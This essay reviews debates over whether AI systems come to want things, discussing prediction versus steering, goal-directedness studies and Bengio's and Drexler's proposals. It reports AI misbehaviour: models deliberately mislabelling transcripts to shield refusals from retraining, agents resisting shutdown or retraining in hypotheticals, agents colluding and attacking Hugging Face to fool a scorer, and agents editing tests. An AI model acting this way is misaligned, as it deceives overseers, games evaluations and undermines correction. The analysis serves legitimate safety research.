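The reviewer also says that the parts of AI agents that set goals, plan and act rely on traditional, interpretable techniques. But in the agents that companies sell in 2026, the trained model writes the plan, picks the next step and changes course when something fails, while the surrounding software mostly supplies tools and passes back results. The reviewer says steering needs feedback, memory, means of acting and persistent goals in addition to prediction, and these agents have at least the first three.

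All the same, none of this happened because the models got better at prediction. Developers trained them to act and gave them tools.

### From steering back to prediction

There is a proven link in the opposite direction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in a simplified world with finitely many states, where each action leads to each next state with some fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Someone gives it goals made up of as many as n steps, and for every goal its chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. They prove that anyone who watches what the agent chooses can work out the world's probabilities, with an error for each probability P of at most

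√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof infers an agent's predictions from the bets it chooses. For example, a robot might have a door button that sometimes sticks. An experimenter tells it to press the button 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the door open at most k times or more than k times. The robot's first move commits it to one of them. If it stops choosing "more than k" when k reaches about 70, it is acting on a 70% chance that the door opens. For a probability of one half and a δ of 10%, the error in this estimate is at most about 0.075 when n is 101, and about 0.0075 when n is 10,001. So an agent that can carry out long plans must contain an accurate predictive model, whether or not anyone set out to give it one.

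Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and that act partly at random, and shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

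However, an agent that only ever has to reach its goal on the very next move needn't contain such a model. The theorem shows that other agents contain the information, but not that they use it to plan. It also doesn't show that prediction leads to steering, since a machine could hold a perfect model of the world and do nothing with it, as Shah said. But a good model supplies most of what steering requires. Richens and colleagues observe that someone with an accurate model can use it to find good plans for any well-defined objective, without further practice in the world.

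### Strong predictors with weak steering

Another reviewer of the book likes the division into prediction and steering, and uses it to argue for building AIs that are strong at prediction and weak at steering. He points out that much of the recent progress in steering came from deliberate efforts, and sees plenty of room to improve prediction without giving AIs many other goals. He would use such systems to forecast the results of different approaches to AI. He expects them to do well by combining large amounts of existing evidence, on problems narrower than inventing something like nuclear physics. That restriction avoids much of the argument about experiments, but the plan depends on his guess that existing evidence can answer the questions that matter.

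Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has the most developed plan of this kind, which he calls Scientist AI. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe one component that generates theories to explain data and another that answers questions by weighing those theories. They argue that the system could help design experiments without being an agent. For example, it might estimate how much each of a hundred possible experiments would reveal, and leave scientists to run the best one.

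The predictor in the 2026 paper learns from a fixed set of statements, and nothing rewards it for what happens after people use its forecasts. The training data also separates facts from claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's announcement that its product is safe is recorded as evidence that the company said so, and the predictor has to judge separately whether the product is safe. This is meant to keep the system from adopting the aims of the people whose words it reads.

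Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To be dangerous in their sense, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare to begin with, and that training doesn't favor them because it never rewards a forecast for its consequences. They state what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but don't supply a finished method. The theorem supports the design, but it is still unclear whether anyone can build a predictor this way that rivals the best agents.

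Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Bengio and colleagues expect hard thinking to take some steering. Their design puts any agency the system needs, including for creative thought, into separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor checks that code's proposals for harm. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can keep the steering outside the predictor, where people can see it and switch it off. The guarantee covers only goals that might arise inside the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues say that it doesn't stop anyone from making the predictor part of an agent. Someone could do that by asking the predictor what each available action would lead to, and writing a short program that takes whichever action leads to the outcome they want.

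## Whether skilled steering amounts to having goals

A predictor turned into an agent would steer, perhaps very well. Whether it would also want anything depends on what "want" means. In *Learning to Want*, the supplement's introduction to the book's third chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares use the word only for behaviour, to mean reliably pushing toward an outcome despite obstacles, with or without feelings. Soares explained the idea in 2023 with a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start talking about its goals without knowing what went on inside.

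Describing skilled steering as "having goals" is a choice of words. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately, step by step, that training for hard tasks produces such behaviour in real machines.

### From a thermostat to a map

*The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, starts with a rock rolling down a hill. The rock stops in the first hollow, so it doesn't want to reach the bottom. A thermostat comes a little closer to wanting because it has feedback, which the rock lacks. It turns on the heat below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F, which keeps the house comfortable in both January and July. A heater on a timer would suit only one kind of weather, so anyone who picks devices by how well they hold the temperature will end up with thermostats. But a thermostat doesn't form expectations or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever.

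Some animals can drop a routine that isn't working. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow, go inside to check it, and come out to fetch the cricket. When he moved the cricket a few inches during the check, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. He reported that he could make her do this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp pulled the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't tell whether she had learned from experience or had a slightly less rigid set of reflexes. In either case, she got past an obstacle that the first wasp didn't.

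A beaver may avoid some failures before they happen. It can probably picture where more twigs would stop a leak, which requires a world model and a search through possible actions. If the first twigs are rotten and snap, the beaver can predict that similar twigs will snap too, and look for different ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this speculation, and expect experts to protest that beavers are cleverer than that.

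Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a driver who memorises turns with one who learns a street map, a difference like that between Alice and Beth. To get between any two of 20 places, the first driver would have to memorise 380 routes, one for each start and finish, and a single closed road could spoil dozens of them. A map and the ability to plan would replace them all. If training rewards an AI for arriving, and the routes keep changing, it will favour changes that bring the system closer to having a map and a planner, even if the developers never asked for either. If every test used the same route, memorised turns would be enough. The shift can also be gradual. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's and used as little energy if a little more flexibility had brought no benefit.

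The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports part of this by showing that idealised agents with long plans must contain an accurate model of their world. The rest is a plausible empirical claim. However, a route planner uses whatever destination somebody enters. It needs a destination for the length of the trip, but it doesn't need to keep the same one afterwards.

### Soares's two claims

By 2023, language models could do a great deal without seeming to want much, and some people asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares answered that these models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact". Long tasks in the real world keep producing surprises, and a system that drifted toward a new target after each surprise would rarely finish. A system that does finish must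 therefore keep returning to the same target.

Soares thought it was almost true by definition that anything that completes a task despite obstacles wants something. That follows if "wanting" just means reaching an outcome despite obstacles, but it limits what we can conclude from the claim. One reader replied that a trivial claim has only trivial consequences, and that an argument for danger would have to add something to it.

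Soares also claimed that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on. His example, like the book's sucralose, comes from evolution: humans who wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends left many descendants, and people with the same wants later invented birth control. Soares expected an AI to end up with a similar tangle of wants. He also warned that a machine good at removing obstacles could treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. He said he had offered less argument for this claim than for the first.

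### Three ways to have a goal

Consider a program that helps its owner travel to Lisbon. It could have this goal in any of three senses:

- Steering on request: when the owner asks how to get to Lisbon, the program produces a good plan.
- Pursuit within a task: when the owner tells it to arrange the trip, it keeps going until the trip is arranged, for example by switching to a train when the flight sells out.
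- A lasting goal: after the trip, it keeps working to send its owner to Lisbon, even during other jobs, and resists anyone who tries to change its settings.

The step from memorising turns to using a map is a good reason to expect systems trained on long and varied tasks to pursue goals within a task, but little reason to expect them to have lasting goals. A driver can find a way around a closed road today without caring about the same destination tomorrow.

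Long tasks make the difference less clear. An agent whose task is to run a company for ten years has to keep that goal for ten years. If someone retrained it in the second year, the company might fail, so the agent would have a reason to prevent retraining even if it cared about nothing beyond the task. Soares's second claim suggests that a lasting goal could also arise because the same network handles many tasks, and training could give it an aim that helps with all of them, such as getting a high score. Neither possibility follows from the advantages of a map, but both are specific enough to look for in real systems.

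### Can a system plan without wanting?

Several of Soares's readers objected that a system can be very good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" without wanting X, and might answer just as well about Y. They argued that if a user can change what the system pursues by changing the question, its wants shouldn't worry anyone, because the arguments about danger depend on goals that people can't control or test for. Another reader defended Soares, noting that he agrees a system can plan for X without wanting X, just as someone who explains how a bank robbery works may simply want to answer the question. Soares doubts only that a system could do long, hard tasks without wanting anything at all.

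Soares also argued that a single answer often isn't enough, because something has to keep revising the plan, as when the experimenter turns out to need stronger magnets. A critic replied that the user could just ask again after each result. That would work, but then the system and the repeated questions together keep pursuing X despite obstacles, so the combination wants X in Soares's sense. This is still safer than a goal inside the system, because people can read the question and change it. The advantage could shrink if developers train the whole arrangement by rewarding success, since that training also changes the system that answers.

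In *Book Review*, the newsletter Changing Lanes's reviewer makes a related objection, that a robotaxi finds a way around a closed road and a chess program defends its queen because their designs produce those outputs from those inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree, and add that both systems want something in the behavioural sense. But the reviewer also asks why general problem-solving must produce persistent goals that an AI would protect from modification, which the example of the driver with the map doesn't explain.

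The reviewer goes too far in saying that a system without genuine wants wouldn't plan around human interference. Stockfish and Deep Blue can't resist a person who tips over the board, but only because they model nothing except chess positions. A planner that modeled its own off switch could avoid being switched off the way Stockfish avoids checkmate, without having any more feeling than Stockfish does.

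Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, objects to saying that computers want things. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, he writes that a computer only follows simple instructions, and that people's inability to understand a complicated program isn't evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to have goals, he says, that is "a property of its training". Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI's wants come from its training. One of Fortnow's readers asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because it is about what a machine reliably brings about, and the machine could do that by following instructions.

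### The missing pressure to survive

Eric Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) makes a better argument against lasting goals by comparing training with evolution. Evolution kept the organisms that survived and reproduced, so animals developed abilities that helped them stay alive. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its performance on tasks, and doesn't score the model on its own survival. Drexler thinks this produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a prompt or a role. He compares training to breeding cattle for docility. Even a system that has learned to win a game hasn't been trained to want to play. Maarten Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* builds on this by distinguishing the drives of evolved creatures, which operate in every context, from the narrow targets of AI systems.

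Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require an AI to have a survival instinct, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. Drexler replies that this is true only of systems that act on their goals instead of merely reasoning about them. He is right, and it also matters how far into the future the goal extends. An agent that wants only to finish a task this afternoon gains nothing from staying switched on afterward.

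The supplement's *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* answers that passivity conflicts with usefulness. Some AIs have been a bit lazy, and their developers retrained them to try harder. Work such as developing medical cures will require even more initiative. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that companies are building agents on purpose, because customers want them.

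Drexler concedes in a footnote that goal-directed or even self-preserving behaviour can come from reinforcement learning (training by reward), imitation of people, a system's design or economic pressure. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks developers and governments can deal with it, because it depends on choices that people make. He proposes organising AI systems like a well-run institution, in which some systems draft plans, others evaluate them, people choose, and further systems carry out the chosen plan with limited authority and resources. This might work, but companies already train agents under roughly the conditions his footnote lists. His argument shows that capable AI could lack lasting goals, but leaves open whether the AI that companies build will.

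### Measuring effort separately from ability

A system that gives up on a task may lack the ability or the persistence, and its score alone can't show which. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

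For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skills would allow 18 cm, and it manages 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skills it has.

Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three, four or five blocks, and ran each version 30 times. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each reading was slightly off. The researchers tested skills such as measuring and building separately, then simulated a model that used them fully to find out what was achievable. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. No model reached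 full goal-directedness on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

The results are mixed for Soares. Models did worse on the larger job partly because they stopped applying skills they had, as he would expect. But the most goal-directed models weren't reliably the best performers, so goal-directedness and performance aren't quite the same thing, at least on small tasks. The models also date from early 2025, and newer agents handle much longer work. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals given in the prompt, so the study doesn't show whether models have lasting goals.

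A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that an agent coped well when researchers changed its task without making it harder. The agent also handled intermediate goals, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

### Do capable models fail more coherently?

If an AI is competently pursuing the wrong goal, its mistakes should be consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question at least 30 times. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an error made up entirely of bias. If its answers scatter, some of the error is variance. Their measure of incoherence is variance as a share of the total:

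incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and safety questions. Errors became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question were also less coherent, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, but the second trend was noisy.

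Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that an AI would relentlessly pursue a strange goal. Suppose a small model's error consists of 20 points of squared bias and 20 of variance, and a large model's consists of 2 points of squared bias and 8 of variance. The large model is less coherent as measured by variance's share of the error, which is 80% rather than 50%, but it steers better because both its bias and its variance are lower.

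The tasks also had correct answers, and the researchers believe the models had been trained toward roughly the right objective. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. Soares's second claim is about that case.

### Preferences beyond the task

The best evidence for something like a lasting goal comes from Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They asked models to grade 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved distressing other AI models, and others involved mass surveillance. The grader had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

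According to the prompt in the standard version, developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so a correct label would help train away the refusals. In the reversed version, they would discourage whatever the grader labelled "compliant". Each model graded 90 times in each version. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time in the standard version and 3.3% in the reversed one. Claude Mythos Preview did so 85.6% and 16.7% of the time, and 27.8% when the prompt included no consequence. Models from other companies gave the wrong label at most 14.4% of the time in the standard version. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about things Claude models tend to care about, so this doesn't show that the other models are more honest graders.

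Changing Lanes added a note to its review in 2026, citing the 74% and 3% figures as if they applied to the models in general. The reviewer now thinks these models steer by the consequences they anticipate, which is "not yet a goal, but it's a gesture toward one". That seems about right, since the graders gave wrong labels to protect future models' willingness to refuse, which nobody had asked them to do. When the prompt let it decline to answer, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time.

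However, the preference was fairly easy to override. When the researchers spelled out that an ethical refusal still counts as non-compliance, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. Mythos Preview mostly stopped giving a usable label, usually because it openly refused. Each grading was also a single exchange, so the study shows that the preference recurs across conversations, but not that any model carried a plan from one to the next.

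### Has wanting grown with longer tasks?

Soares's first claim implies that want-like behaviour should increase as AI systems manage longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of the tasks they can complete has grown exponentially. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. These findings are strong evidence that agents pursue outcomes within a task, but so far they show little sign of the lasting ambitions that the book warns about.

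A month later, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been working alone, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than stealing answers. The investigators had to rely heavily on other AI systems, which were often unreliable, to read the huge volume of records. Still, their account fits Soares's second claim well, because the agents pursued a passing score when OpenAI wanted to know whether they could do the tasks.

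Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She was struck that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and that agents often helped others with no benefit to their own task. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating was a single agent editing its tests. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that continued after individual agents had stopped, and the group could keep pursuing a goal through its messages.

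Pursuit of goals within a task seems to have grown along with the ability to do long tasks. This doesn't prove that one requires the other, because companies have been training for ability and initiative together. When Soares made his claim, one reader predicted that AI would manage long tasks, such as writing a novel with foreshadowing, without general goals that carry over between situations. The evidence from 2026 doesn't rule that out. A better test would be to build a system like Drexler's, which keeps planning, choosing and acting separate, and see whether it can match the best agents on long tasks.
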